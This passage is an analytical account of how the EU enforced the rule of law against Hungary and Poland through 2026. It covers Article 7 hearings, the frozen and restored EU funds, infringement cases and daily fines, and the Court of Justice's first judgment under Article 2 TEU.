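The member state chairing the Council, which changes every six months, also has some control over how often a case comes up. Belgium held a hearing on Hungary in June 2024, and its foreign minister, Hadja Lahbib, said the matter should stay on the agenda until the outstanding issues were resolved (IEU Monitoring, 2024). Hungary took over the chair the following week and held no hearing on itself during its six months.

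Governments had several reasons to avoid a vote. Orbán could present a failed vote as an acquittal. A successful one would have angered Hungary without bringing a sanction any closer, because a veto would still block the next stage. Governments also needed Hungary's agreement on other matters that require unanimity, such as sanctions against Russia, and some may have worried about becoming the next target.

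Party ties also mattered. Orbán's party, Fidesz, belonged to the European People's Party (EPP), the EU's main centre-right alliance, until 2021. Maurice (2026) writes in *Hungary after Orbán* that the EPP protected him until then. Critics cited in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Article 7(1) TEU mechanism (preventive arm)* (2020) object more generally that Article 7 leaves the decision to partisan actors instead of impartial institutions.

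### What the procedure achieved without a vote

Hungary's government dismissed the procedure as a political witch hunt, and the European Parliament said the situation in Hungary got worse while it was open. The procedure still had some practical effects.

The Commission's Article 7 proposal against Poland could affect court cases without any vote in the Council. In July 2018 the Court of Justice considered whether Ireland had to surrender a suspect to Poland under a European arrest warrant. It held that a judge in that position must examine whether the suspect would get a fair trial, and that the proposal was particularly relevant evidence. A unanimous finding of breach would have allowed the EU to suspend the arrest warrant system for Poland altogether.

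The procedure also covered more issues than the EU's other instruments. The Council of the EU's *General Affairs Council* (2026) lists the twelve areas of concern in the Parliament's proposal, including the electoral system, privacy, freedom of religion, academic freedom and the rights of Roma and Jews. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee argues that other EU procedures do not or cannot deal with some of these. Parliamentary delegations visited Hungary twice, which led to detailed reports in 2022 and 2025.

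It is harder to tell whether the procedure worked as a signal. Maurice writes that EU procedures, together with support for civil society, helped to sustain resistance to the PiS government in Poland. But Poland was also facing court cases and the loss of EU money, so it is difficult to separate out the effect of Article 7. The procedure may also have had the opposite effect, because each hearing that ended without a vote gave Hungary, and any government thinking of following it, more reason to believe that the EU would never impose a sanction.

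The procedure had not stopped Orbán's government, and its record proved most useful after he lost, when it served as a list of things for the new government to repair. In June 2026 the new government reported to the other members on how it planned to address the concerns in the 2018 proposal and the later reports.

### How Poland's procedure ended

Article 7 provides for lifting a suspension of rights but not for ending a procedure in which the Council has made no finding. In Poland's case, the Commission withdrew its own proposal in May 2024.

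Donald Tusk's government had then been in office for less than six months. According to Maurice, the Commission relied on the government's action plan for restoring the rule of law and on some corrections that PiS had already made. Most of the plan still needed legislation, which the president could block. By April 2026 the government had not fully carried out the plan. The contested National Council of the Judiciary was still overseeing appointments, and about a third of all serving judges and 60% of those on the Supreme Court had been appointed under it. Maurice concludes that the "clear risk" that had justified the procedure had arguably never gone away.

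Critics called the decision to close the procedure premature and political. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Tusk both belong to the EPP. But there was a reasonable case for closing it. The procedure was meant to change a government's conduct, and the new government wanted the reforms the EU was asking for. Continuing to accuse the government might have weakened it at home while doing little to move a hostile Polish president. Maurice replies that the EU gave up a way to pressure those blocking the reforms. The EU could legally open a new procedure, but doing so against the same Tusk government would be politically difficult.

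### Where Hungary's procedure stands

Péter Magyar's government began asking for an end to the procedure within weeks of taking office. Its representatives first updated ministers on 26 May 2026, which the Council of the EU's *General Affairs Council, 26 May 2026* (2026) lists under "any other business". A fuller update followed on 16 June. According to the Council of the EU's *General Affairs Council, 16 June 2026* (2026), the Commission also reported on its talks with Hungary about the conditions attached to EU money. Wahl records that the ministers did not decide to close the procedure.

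The Hungarian Helsinki Committee had advised them not to do so a week before the June meeting. It welcomed the government's promises but argued that ministers could not yet make an informed decision, because few of the promises had become law and nobody could tell how new laws would work in practice. It also warned against relying on the self-restraint of another government with a two-thirds majority.

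After meeting the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, in June, Magyar announced that they had agreed the procedure should conclude by autumn, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungary nears exit from Article 7 procedure after Magyar-Metsola talks* (2026). But Metsola could not end it alone, because the Parliament had made the proposal and its members would have to vote on withdrawing it.

Genovese reports that this takes a two-thirds majority, or 480 of the 719 members. That figure assumes that everyone votes. The rule requires two thirds of the votes cast, so fewer would be enough if some members stayed away or abstained, as long as at least 360, a majority of all members, voted in favour.

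The EPP, which includes Magyar's Tisza party, has 184 members and wants the procedure to end. The EPP Group's *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* (2026) argued that Hungary was no longer breaching the EU's core values, and its *Hungary’s reforms prompt call to end Article 7 proceedings* (2026) repeated the call after a delegation visit. Three groups further to the right, with almost 200 members in total, have always regarded Article 7 as interference in national politics and were likely to vote the same way. Together, the four groups have about 380 votes, which is more than half of the Parliament but would reach two thirds only if no more than about 190 members voted against. The Socialists and the liberal Renew group can therefore decide the outcome.

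Both groups acknowledged Hungary's progress but wanted a thorough assessment first. Tineke Strik, the Dutch member in charge of the file, told Genovese that she would work through a checklist, which included the repeal of a law restricting children's access to material about homosexuality and gender transition. The government had not repealed the law or said it would, although the Court of Justice had ruled in April 2026 that the law breached the EU's founding values.

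A parliamentary delegation visited Hungary in late October. *Az EP-delegáció szerint sok pozitív változás történt Magyarországon, de maradtak még aggályaik* (Karóczkai, 2026) reports that the delegation saw many positive changes but still had concerns and expected further progress. In December the Socialists were demanding more democratic reforms before they would agree to end the procedure. Euronews reported that the question had by then become entangled in negotiations over the Parliament's mid-term reshuffle, in which the political groups divide up its senior posts. Strik expected to finish her report in early 2027.

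## Withholding EU money from members that breach the rule of law

Hungary has kept its vote under Article 7 but has lost more than €2 billion in EU money. Since 2021, Regulation 2020/2092, known as the Conditionality Regulation, has allowed the EU to withhold money from a member whose rule-of-law breaches threaten the EU budget. A decision to do so needs only a qualified majority of governments. The EU has imposed measures under the regulation only on Hungary, although it has withheld larger sums from both Hungary and Poland under other rules.

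### How the Conditionality Regulation works

The Commission must first show that the breach affects the sound management of the EU budget, or seriously risks doing so, in a "sufficiently direct" way. Rigged public tenders easily meet this test because EU grants pay for many of them. Prosecutors' failure to pursue fraud may meet it too, but a takeover of public television generally would not. In *Report on the implementation of the rule of law conditionality regime*, written for the European Parliament, Germain and Hohlmeier (2025) acknowledge that the required link to the budget makes the Regulation difficult to use.

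The Commission then sends the government a written notice of its findings. The government has between one and three months to reply and can offer remedies. If these do not satisfy the Commission, it tells the government what measures it plans to propose, allows a month for comments and then sends a proposal to the Council. The Council normally has one month to decide, or up to three in exceptional cases. It can adopt or amend the proposal by qualified majority.

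Unlike under Article 7, the accused government can vote, but two governments cannot protect each other by voting against sanctions. Blocking a proposal takes 13 governments, or at least four that represent more than 35% of the EU's population. Hungary and Poland together have about 11%. Suppose again that each of the other 26 governments is 90% likely to support a sanction. The chance that all 26 do so is about 6%, but the chance that at least 15 do so, the minimum number needed, is almost 100%.

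The Council can suspend commitments, which are the EU's promises to pay for future projects. If the member does not fix the problem in time, the money lapses without a further vote. A commitment suspended in 2022, for example, cannot return to the budget after 2024. Delay after a suspension therefore costs the member money, whereas under Article 7 an accused member benefits when the other governments do nothing. In the external incentives model, p is then close to 1, and the outcome depends on whether the government values the money more than avoiding the reform.

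### How Hungary and Poland delayed its use

In November 2020 Hungary and Poland tried to stop the Regulation by blocking the EU's seven-year budget and its pandemic recovery fund, both of which needed unanimity. EU leaders ended the dispute in December by leaving the text intact but postponing its use. The Commission would propose no measures until it had written guidelines, and it would not finish those until the Court of Justice had ruled on any challenge. The two governments then sued.

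The Regulation took effect on 1 January 2021, but the Commission waited to apply it. The European Commission (2026) later cited the pending court cases in reply to criticism of the delay. Parliament thought a promise among leaders could not suspend a law, and in October 2021 it sued the Commission for failing to act.

Hungary and Poland argued that the EU had created a second Article 7 without the unanimity requirement, and that "the rule of law" was too vague a standard. The Court rejected both challenges in full on 16 February 2022. It accepted that the Regulation protects the budget, whereas Article 7 penalises serious breaches of the EU's values whether or not they involve money. It also found that case law and the members' constitutional traditions had defined the rule of law clearly enough. The Court held that members have a continuing obligation to respect the EU's values and must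 meet it to enjoy the benefits of membership, including EU funds.

The Commission published its guidelines in March 2022. It sent Hungary a notice in April, almost 16 months after the compromise that delayed the process and shortly after Viktor Orbán had won his fourth successive election.

### Three ways to withhold money

Press reports often give a single total for Hungary's frozen funds, but the EU withheld the money through three channels with different conditions.

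The second channel covers cohesion funds, which mainly support poorer regions, and several smaller funds. Members must respect the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights when they spend this money, and the Commission can refuse to pay them until they do. It does not need a vote in the Council. In 2022 the Commission found four failings in Hungary, concerning judicial independence, academic freedom, asylum and the law restricting children's access to material about homosexuality.

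The third channel is the recovery fund, which pays members for completing agreed reforms and investments, called milestones. For Hungary, the Commission designated a group of rule-of-law reforms as "super milestones", which the country had to complete before any of its payment requests could succeed. The reforms required under the three channels overlap, so one law can help release money from more than one channel.

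| Channel | Amount withheld from Hungary | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionality Regulation | €6.3 billion | About €2.1 billion lost; €4.2 billion restored in October 2026 |
| Charter conditions on cohesion and related funds | €10.2 billion over judicial independence, and smaller sums over the other failings | €10.2 billion made available in December 2023 |
| Recovery fund milestones | €10.4 billion, revised to €10 billion in 2026 | Payment request under assessment |

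Eunews (2026) reported that €3.5 billion of Hungary's revised recovery money consists of loans rather than grants, so Hungary would have to repay it.

### What Hungary lost under the Regulation

Reuters' *In a first, EU moves to cut money for Hungary* (2022) reported that the Commission proposed on 18 September 2022 to suspend about €7.5 billion in funding for Hungary. This was 65% of three cohesion programmes, for the environment and energy efficiency, transport, and regional development. Hungary's government had offered 17 remedies, including fewer public tenders with only one bidder and a new Integrity Authority to look for corruption in EU spending. The Council reduced the share to 55%, or €6.3 billion, and adopted the measures on 15 December 2022, with only Hungary and Poland voting against.

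Telex's *Hungary starts year with loss of more than €1 billion* links the reduction to Hungary's progress on its promises. Germain and Hohlmeier complain that the Council never justified the reduction. Bargaining probably also played a part, since Hungary dropped its vetoes on an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and on a global minimum tax for companies in the same week.

The Council also barred new EU funding for Hungary's public interest trusts. Orbán's government had transferred most of the country's public universities to these foundations, many of which had politicians on their boards. Their universities could no longer get new money from Erasmus+, which pays for student exchanges, or from the research programme Horizon Europe.

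At the end of 2024, €1.04 billion lapsed, and about €1.08 billion more lapsed a year later. That left €4.2 billion of the €6.3 billion, which the Council later restored. Each loss was worth about 0.5% of Hungary's annual economic output, a noticeable amount but one a government can survive. Orbán's communications director denied that the money was gone, saying that people lose phones and handkerchiefs, not EU funds, but the minister who had negotiated with the Commission admitted that Hungary would lose it.

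János Bóka, Hungary's minister for EU affairs, planned to recover the money as "reparations" in talks on the EU budget for 2028–2034. That budget requires unanimity, so Hungary would have had a veto again.

### The release of December 2023

The Council can block or release money by qualified majority, but governments often negotiate these decisions alongside unrelated ones that need unanimity. A member facing a sanction can therefore veto one of the unrelated decisions and ask for concessions in return for lifting its veto. The European Court of Auditors has warned of this weakness.

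On 13 December 2023 the Commission decided that Hungary had met the Charter condition on judicial independence, which made it eligible for about €10.2 billion. The next day EU leaders met to discuss opening accession talks with Ukraine and giving it €50 billion in aid, both of which Orbán opposed. He left the room while the other leaders approved the talks, but he blocked the aid until February 2024.

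Many members of the European Parliament believed the Commission had bought Orbán's consent. "EU decisions cannot be bought and sold with cash," said Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, in Greens/EFA's *MEPs clear path for Parliament to sue Commission*. The Commission answered that Hungary had carried out the judicial reforms it had asked for. The timing is suspicious, and Orbán gave way on the talks. But he blocked the aid even after the Commission's decision, so any bargain either was incomplete or did not cover the aid.

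Parliament took the Commission to the Court of Justice in March 2024. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advises the Court, recommended in February 2026 that it annul the release. According to the CJEU's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026), she found that the Commission had allowed payment before some of the required laws were in force or being applied. She found that it had not properly assessed the independence of Hungary's Supreme Court or appointments to the Constitutional Court, and had not dealt adequately with newer laws that might cancel out the reforms. She also found that it had not explained why it departed from its own conditions. However, she found too little evidence that the Commission had misused its powers in the suspected bargain.

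Her opinion does not bind the judges, though they typically follow such advice, according to Euronews (2026). They had not ruled by late August 2026, when eucrim's *Case C-225/24* listed only the application and the opinion. Annulment would require the Commission to deal with the consequences for money that Hungary had become eligible for under Orbán, and the government that replaced him would bear any cost.

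### What reforms followed

The threat of losing EU money led Hungary in 2022 and 2023 to set up the Integrity Authority, give courts a way to review prosecutors' decisions to drop corruption cases and pass a package of judicial reforms. EU officials told Telex in spring 2023 that Hungary had met many of the conditions, and by that autumn a full agreement seemed close.

Progress then stopped. In January 2024 Hungary's negotiator said talks had stalled over the public interest trusts, and later that year Bóka said the government now regarded the conditions as purely political. In December 2024 Hungary notified the Commission of a law on the trusts. The law did not remove the risk of conflicts of interest on their boards, according to the Commission's statement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches*.

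The external incentives model offers one explanation for the change. Once €10.2 billion had become available, Hungary had less to gain from further reform, and the remaining reforms were harder to accept, because giving up the trusts meant losing influence over universities and their assets. Bóka's hope of recovering the money through the next budget would have reduced the incentive further. The timing fits this explanation, but each side blamed the other's lack of political will, and a single case is not enough to separate these causes.

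Even full compliance with the 17 remedies would have left much of Orbán's system unchanged. Because the Regulation requires a link to the budget, the remedies covered tenders, conflicts of interest, audits and prosecution, but not the electoral system or the media. Hungary's parliament passed the law creating the Sovereignty Protection Office on 12 December 2023, the day before the Commission released the €10.2 billion. Germain and Hohlmeier criticise the Commission for considering only the original problems when it reviewed the suspension in 2023 and 2024.

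### Whether frozen money influenced the elections

The EU withheld money from Poland through cohesion and recovery funds, not under the Conditionality Regulation. Before the 2023 election, Donald Tusk promised to get the recovery money released. In Hungary, Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, also campaigned on bringing EU funds home, which Magyar said totaled 8 trillion forints, or about €21 billion.

Both opposition parties evidently thought the subject would win votes. This fits Kartal's argument that outside pressure works when an opposition can use it, but it does not show that the money changed many votes. Both countries had had high inflation, and Hungary's economy had barely grown for several years. Magyar rose to prominence after a 2024 scandal over a presidential pardon in a child abuse case. Orbán won easily in April 2022, when the EU had not yet approved Hungary's recovery plan and was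 paying nothing from it.

Voters may also not have noticed every loss. The EU usually reimburses cohesion spending afterwards, so a successful applicant can still get its grant from the national budget while the government bears the cost. Hungary's economy minister denied that the money was missing from the economy, arguing that the government had announced tenders worth much more than the available budget.

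Fidesz told voters that the Commission was withholding the money for political reasons and waiting for the government to lose. The Commission's quick agreements with the new governments in both countries made that accusation easier to believe, although those governments also wanted reforms that the old ones had refused. The principle had broad public support. In an EU-wide Eurobarometer poll in spring 2025, 85% of respondents agreed that EU funds should depend on respect for the rule of law and democratic principles.

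### Who bears the loss

Students and researchers had no control over who sat on their universities' boards. By summer 2023, trust-run universities were already complaining that they had lost millions of euros, and the government was funding replacement programmes. The Council lifted the restrictions in October 2026, but Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026) reported that the universities might not rejoin the two programmes until spring 2027.

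The Regulation requires a sanctioned government to keep paying the people and organisations it has promised EU money. Germain and Hohlmeier call this protection largely theoretical, because the procedures for paying recipients directly are cumbersome and communication with them is sporadic. They want the Commission to assess the likely harm before it proposes a sanction, especially to small businesses, universities and civil society groups. They also want it to enforce the government's duty to pay, and to make it easier for local authorities and others to receive money while the central government is under sanction.

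If a government uses EU grants to reward its supporters, a sanction could hurt it more when the EU pays recipients directly, because the government would no longer decide who gets the money. This could outweigh the benefit to the government of avoiding complaints from people who would otherwise lose funding. Direct payment would be difficult in practice because national authorities choose and supervise most cohesion projects, and the Commission would need another body to do that work.

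Another risk is that a government could make up for lost funds by moving money between programmes. Hungary asked to shift €545 million of frozen funds to new priorities, which worried members of Parliament. A Commission spokesperson said in Euronews' *EU to release €545 million of frozen funds for Hungary* that the Commission would not pay out the reprogrammed money while Hungary failed the academic freedom condition. Germain and Hohlmeier want the Commission to reject all such transfers because of this risk.

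### Paying Poland for a plan and Hungary for laws

In February 2024, eleven weeks after Tusk took office, the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion. It relied largely on an action plan, and most of the laws in that plan had not yet been passed. The Commission later also used the plan to close the Article 7 procedure.

If the EU had waited for Poland to enact the laws before releasing the money, President Duda could have used his veto to keep it from a government he opposed. But once the money was flowing, neither he nor his successor faced blame for losing it by vetoing the laws.

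On 25 May 2026, as Hungary's new government negotiated its own terms, the legal scholars John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele warned the Commission against repeating what it had done in Poland. In their article, which Wahl summarises, they argued that the EU should release money only when a country has enacted the necessary laws and its authorities are applying them. Advocate General Ćapeta had reached the same conclusion in February. A week after the article, another lawyer, Gábor Spuller, added that the Commission should check whether institutions were becoming independent again, because an end to the violations would not show that they were.

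The agreement that Magyar and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced on 29 May was stricter than Poland's. Hungary would get the money only after adopting reforms and carrying out investments, and it had until 31 August to meet the recovery fund's objectives. The agreement covered €10 billion from the recovery fund and €6.4 billion in cohesion money, together worth around 13% of Hungary's annual budget according to IntelliNews' *Hungary reaches historic political deal with EC on unlocking €16.4bn* (2026). The cohesion figure probably combines the €4.2 billion left under the Conditionality Regulation with about €2.2 billion still blocked by the Charter conditions.

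Magyar could accept these terms more easily than Tusk could have, because his two-thirds majority let him pass whatever the Commission required. Hungary had adopted more than 100 pieces of legislation by the deadline, its investment minister said in Xinhua's *Hungary meets conditions to unlock 10 bln euros in EU recovery funds* (2026). The money probably does not explain why Magyar wanted to fight corruption, since he had promised to do so anyway, but the deadline helps explain how quickly he acted.

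Hungary reported its remedies under the Conditionality Regulation on 9 September, and two weeks later the Commission proposed lifting the 2022 measures. The Brussels Times' *EU considers restoring €4.2b funding as Hungary claims rule of law progress* (2026) lists the reforms the Commission credited, including tighter procurement rules, fuller declarations of officials' assets, a stronger Integrity Authority and membership of the European Public Prosecutor's Office. The Council agreed on 13 October, less than three months before another year's commitments would have lapsed. Its decision restored the EU's promise to fund projects, but Hungary receives the money only as it carries them out.

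The recovery money was still undergoing checks in late November. The Commission found that Hungary had met 126 of the 127 milestones in its request and partly met the other, a report evaluating its tax rules. This assessment was preliminary, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark* (2026). A committee of national finance officials had four weeks to give an opinion, and Hungary had two months to comment on the missed milestone. Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026) cites sources who said any deduction would be "minimal".

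Hungary's terms met the first half of Morijn and Scheppele's test, since the laws existed before the Commission approved the money. The second half is harder to judge. The Commission said it had examined how Hungary was implementing the remedies, but many were only weeks or months old. No one can tell whether new rules on prosecution work, for instance, until prosecutors have taken difficult cases to court.

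The EU loses leverage once it has paid a member, just as it does after accession. The Regulation has no express provision for a government that reverses its reforms after the Council lifts a suspension. Germain and Hohlmeier want later audits, a quick return to suspension and, where appropriate, recovery of the money. For the budget that begins in 2028, the Commission has proposed rules under which it could suspend all payments to a backsliding member (Zsiros 2025, *EU takes rule of law battle with Hungary to next level*). Every government must agree to that budget, including any that expects to lose money under it.

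## Infringement cases and daily fines at the EU Court of Justice

In an infringement case, the Commission takes a member to the EU Court of Justice for breaking EU law. It does not need the other governments' approval. A member that ignores the judgment can face a second case and a fine. Hungary has owed €1 million a day since June 2024 for ignoring a judgment on asylum. Poland's fines over its disciplinary system for judges came to more than €500 million. Both governments refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from their EU funds.

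### From the first letter to a fine

Under Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission starts an infringement case with a letter of formal notice, which describes the suspected breach and asks for a reply, usually within two months. If the reply does not satisfy the Commission, it sends a reasoned opinion with its legal arguments and a final deadline, after which it can sue. The Court considers the situation on the day that deadline expired, so a government that repeals the disputed law later can still lose. Article 259 allows another member state to sue instead, but few have.

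Even an undisputed case can take years. *Commission v Estonia (Directive lanceurs d'alerte)* (2025) concerned Estonia's failure to write an EU directive on protecting whistleblowers into its national law by December 2021. The Commission sent a first letter in January 2022 and a reasoned opinion that July, then sued in March 2023. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in March 2025, although Estonia had admitted the breach from the beginning. The case took this long partly because the Court paused it to decide a similar one against Poland first.

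A judgment in an infringement case only declares that the state has broken EU law. As the European Commission (2022) explains, the Court cannot annul a national law or order the state to compensate the people it harmed. The state has to change the law itself. If it does not, the Commission can bring a second case under Article 260 and ask for a lump sum for the time already lost, a penalty for each further day, or both. The Court can fine a state in the first judgment only when the state has failed to notify the Commission of the national laws that put a directive into effect, as Estonia did.

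### How the Commission calculates a daily penalty

The Commission proposes an amount by multiplying four numbers:

daily penalty = flat rate × seriousness × duration × n

The flat rate has been €3,560 since March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Annual update of data used for calculation of financial sanctions* (2026). The seriousness factor runs from 1 to 20. The duration factor is 0.1 for each month since the first judgment, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 3. The last factor, n, represents ability to pay, calculated as the country's economic output divided by the average for all members. The Commission used to count population as well, but the Court objected in April 2024 that a larger population does not necessarily make a state better able to pay. The Commission's *Modification of the calculation method for financial sanctions* (2025) removed population from the calculation.

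Suppose Hungary has ignored a judgment for 15 months and the Commission rates the breach at 12. Hungary's n is 0.31, so the proposed penalty is 3,560 × 12 × 1.5 × 0.31, or €19,865 a day. The table shows the penalty for the same breach in other countries and the maximum the formula allows.

| Country | n | Penalty per day in this example | Maximum per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malta | 0.03 | €1,922 | €6,408 |
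| Hungary | 0.31 | €19,865 | €66,216 |
| Poland | 1.27 | €81,382 | €271,272 |
| Germany | 6.49 | €415,879 | €1,386,264 |

The lump sum works in much the same way, with a lower flat rate of €1,190 for each day of the breach and a minimum that depends on the country, currently €1.03 million for Hungary.

The Commission says the penalty must exceed what the state gains from the breach, but its formula doesn't measure that gain. In the external incentives model, the gain is D, the domestic cost of complying. A government might give up an illegal subsidy to save €20,000 a day, but it would hardly give up control of its judges for that. The Court is not bound by the Commission's figure, and in its largest cases it has set penalties far above what the formula would give.

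### Daily fines before the final judgment

A judgment two years away does little for judges whom a government is dismissing now, so the Court can order a state to suspend a measure while the case continues. The applicant must show that its case is plausible, that the matter is urgent and that the balance of interests favours suspension. In November 2017, in a dispute over logging in Poland's Białowieża Forest, the Court decided that it could back such orders with daily fines. The treaty does not mention fines at this stage, but it allows "any necessary interim measures".

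An interim order can work without a fine. After PiS lowered the retirement age for judges on Poland's Supreme Court, the EU Court of Justice ordered Poland in October 2018 to let the retired judges return, and parliament changed the law within about two months. The Court issued no such order for the Hungarian judges whom Fidesz had retired early. It ruled in their favour in November 2012, after the government had replaced many of them.

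Poland's government was less cooperative over the Turów coal mine, which lies next to the Czech border. The Czech government complained that the mine was draining its groundwater and sued under Article 259. In May 2021 the Court ordered Poland to stop digging. Poland refused, saying it needed the electricity from the neighbouring power station, and in September the Court imposed a fine of €500,000 a day. The two governments settled in February 2022, when Poland agreed to pay €45 million in compensation. By then Poland owed about €68 million in fines, which the Commission deducted from its EU funds. Poland argued that the settlement had cancelled the debt, but the General Court, the EU's lower court, disagreed in May 2024. The fine may have made Poland keener to settle, but the mine kept working throughout, despite the Court's order.

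The larger Polish fine concerned the disciplinary chamber and the law against questioning other judges' status. In July 2021 the Court ordered Poland to suspend both, and on 27 October it set a fine of €1 million a day because Poland had not complied. Poland replaced the chamber with another in the summer of 2022. In April 2023 the Court's vice-president decided that Poland had partly complied and halved the fine. By the time the Court gave its final judgment against Poland on 5 June 2023, the fines had passed half a billion euros in total, according to Telex's *Hungary misses deadline for aligning asylum law with EU legislation* (2024).

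Interim orders lapse when the Court decides the case, so the Commission's victory ended the fine. Many of the judges and institutions at issue were still in place, but the Commission would have had to start an Article 260 case to fine Poland again. Poland still owed the fines that had already accumulated. According to Agence Europe's *Polish justice reform, Poland ordered to pay €320.2 million*, in February 2025 the General Court rejected Poland's challenges to the recovery of €320.2 million of this debt.

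Poland closed its disciplinary chamber under pressure from both the fine and the EU's recovery money, which was worth many times more and was also conditional on the closure. Nobody can separate the effects of the two.

### Hungary's asylum fine

The Commission first wrote to Hungary about its asylum rules in December 2015. Five years later, the Court found that Hungary had made it very hard to apply for asylum, had unlawfully detained applicants in "transit zones" at the border and had sent people back across the border fence without the procedure EU law requires. By then Hungary had closed the transit zones, but it now required most people to visit its embassy in Belgrade or Kyiv before they could apply. Only a few dozen people applied for asylum in 2023.

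On 13 June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million plus €1 million for each further day of non-compliance. Barrett, in *Introductory Note to Case C-123/22, Comm'n v. Hung. (C.J.E.U.)*, describes the lump sum as a record and the daily penalty as equal to the previous record. Telex's *European Court of Justice imposes €200 million fine on Hungary* (2024) reports that €900,000 of the daily penalty is for the asylum system and €100,000 for deportations. The daily penalty is about 60 times the €16,000 or so that the Commission had requested, and 15 times the formula's current maximum for Hungary. The judges justified the sum by finding that Hungary was deliberately avoiding a whole common policy, which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Asylum policy* (2024) calls "an unprecedented and extremely serious infringement of EU law".

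Hungary missed a first deadline for the lump sum in late August 2024 and a second on 17 September. Euronews reported that the Commission then began offsetting, which means subtracting the debt from money it was about to pay Hungary. Szabó (2025), in *Regarding the Execution of the Judgment of the Court of Justice*, obtained an account of the process from the Commission's budget department. Hungary had paid nothing and had not told the Commission of any steps to comply. The Commission had already recovered €293 million plus interest, which covered the lump sum and three months of penalties. Interest starts 45 days after Hungary receives each demand, at 8% a year, which is 3.5 percentage points above the European Central Bank's main rate at the beginning of June 2024.

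Soon after the April 2026 election, Euromaidan Press' *The €35 billion Hungary lost while Orbán picked fights with Brussels* put the deductions at nearly €900 million. By early December, the lump sum and daily penalties totaled about €1.1 billion.

Despite its size, the fine did not make Viktor Orbán's government comply. A million euros a day is less than 0.2% of Hungary's economic output, and the dispute was politically useful to a government that had campaigned against migration for years. In September 2024 officials displayed a row of buses and threatened to send migrants to Brussels in them. In the model's terms, p had reached 1, but S was still smaller than D.

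Péter Magyar's government wants to end the fine but keep strict border controls. In July 2026 Magyar asked for the money back, arguing that other members were now adopting similar border policies (Zsiros, *Hungary's Magyar demands migration fine refund from EU*, 2026). That is a better argument for changing EU asylum law than for a refund, since the Court fined Hungary for ignoring a judgment. In June the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which works with asylum seekers, had urged the government to find lawful and humane solutions instead of building new camps (XpatLoop, *Helsinki Committee*, 2026).

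By September the two sides were exploring whether Hungary could let two temporary migration laws lapse without softening its border policy. Experts doubted that this would satisfy the Court, Euronews' *Expiring migration laws could be key to unlocking Hungary's EU fines* (2026) reported. The Commission has to keep demanding payment for as long as the breach continues, and its spokesperson said in ma.hu's *Uniós szóvivő* that Hungary and the Court would have to examine what steps were possible. In November Magyar hoped for an agreement before the end of the year, according to Bódog's *Még idén megállapodna Magyar Péter a napi 1 millió eurós uniós kényszerítő* (2026). The fine was still running on 2 December. Márton Hajdu, a politician from Magyar's party, thought the Commission could soon end it, but Brussels still insisted on full compliance, according to Euronews' *Hungary hopeful of deal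 to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines* (2026).

### The first judgment on the EU's founding values

Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union lists the EU's founding values. For decades most lawyers assumed that only the governments could enforce it, through Article 7. To bring a case, the Commission had to find a more specific rule that a member had broken. From 2018 the Court made this easier in cases about judges. According to SIEPS, a Swedish research institute, the Court held that another article, on effective legal protection in national courts, gives concrete form to the values in Article 2. The Commission relied on that article in its cases against Poland.

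On 21 April 2026, in Case C-769/22, the Court found for the first time that a member had breached Article 2 itself. All the judges sat, which happens only in exceptionally important cases. The case concerned Hungary's 2021 law restricting children's access to material about homosexuality and gender transition. Sixteen member governments and the European Parliament joined the case on the Commission's side. Sixteen governments would have been too few for even the first finding under Article 7, which needs 21.

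The Court upheld all of the Commission's complaints. The Hungarian law restricted the freedom to provide services, including broadcasting and online services. It violated several rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including human dignity, and it gave too many people access to criminal records. Hungary argued that it was protecting children and respecting parents' wishes. According to *Values of the European Union* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), the judges accepted that these aims can justify restrictions and that member states have some freedom to decide what is unsuitable for minors. But the law treated any portrayal of homosexuality or gender transition as harmful, whatever its content, and the judges held that a state can protect children without discriminating in this way.

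A breach of Article 2 must be "manifest and particularly serious", so grave that it is incompatible with the EU's identity as a legal order for a pluralist society. According to I-CONnect's *Making Article 2 TEU Justiciable*, breaking an EU law that puts the article's values into practice is not enough, and violating several Charter rights at once is at most a sign of such a breach. Hungary's law met the test because it was a coordinated set of measures that stigmatised people solely for their sexual orientation or gender identity, and because its title associated them with convicted paedophiles. The Court also refused to let Hungary defend the law by appealing to its national identity.

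De Groot (2026), in *Hungary's anti-LGBTI law and EU values*, quotes the EU Court of Justice's statement that respect for the EU's values is not just a requirement that a candidate state must meet to join and "which it may disregard after its accession". The Court had already ruled in a Maltese case in 2021 that a member state may not lower its protection of those values after joining.

In principle the Commission could now sue over matters that little specific EU law covers, such as an electoral system rigged in favour of the ruling party. The law firm Arendt's commentary, *C-769/22*, reads the judgment as allowing a case based on Article 2 alone. But Hungary's law also broke many other rules, so Hungary would have lost even without Article 2, and the Court has not yet decided a case that rested only on that article. De Groot thinks that Hungary's 2025 ban on Pride events would also breach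 Article 2. That is a fairly easy extension, because the ban relied on the same law. It is harder to say when a series of individually defensible changes to courts, constituencies and broadcasters becomes a manifest breach.

The judgment has critics. *The Never-Ending Story of European Values* (Martín Rodríguez, 2026) examines problems with turning Article 2 into a separate standard of review. One general objection is that words such as "pluralism" give judges little guidance. Another is that the governments deliberately kept the decision on whether a state has breached the values for themselves when they required unanimity in Article 7. The Court answers that Article 7 is not the only way to enforce the values. This seems right as a reply to the second objection, because the two procedures have different consequences. Only Article 7 can take away a member's vote, while a state that loses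 in court must change its law and risks a fine if it does not. The objection about vagueness is stronger. The strict test limits the problem, but only later cases can show how strictly the Court will apply it.

### Why a won case may come too late

The Court ruled on the 2021 law almost five years after Hungary's parliament passed it and nine days after Orbán lost the election. The Commission took 17 months to bring the case, and the Court took another 40 to decide it. The judgment imposed no fine, so any penalty would require a second case. In the asylum dispute, the second case added three and a half years.

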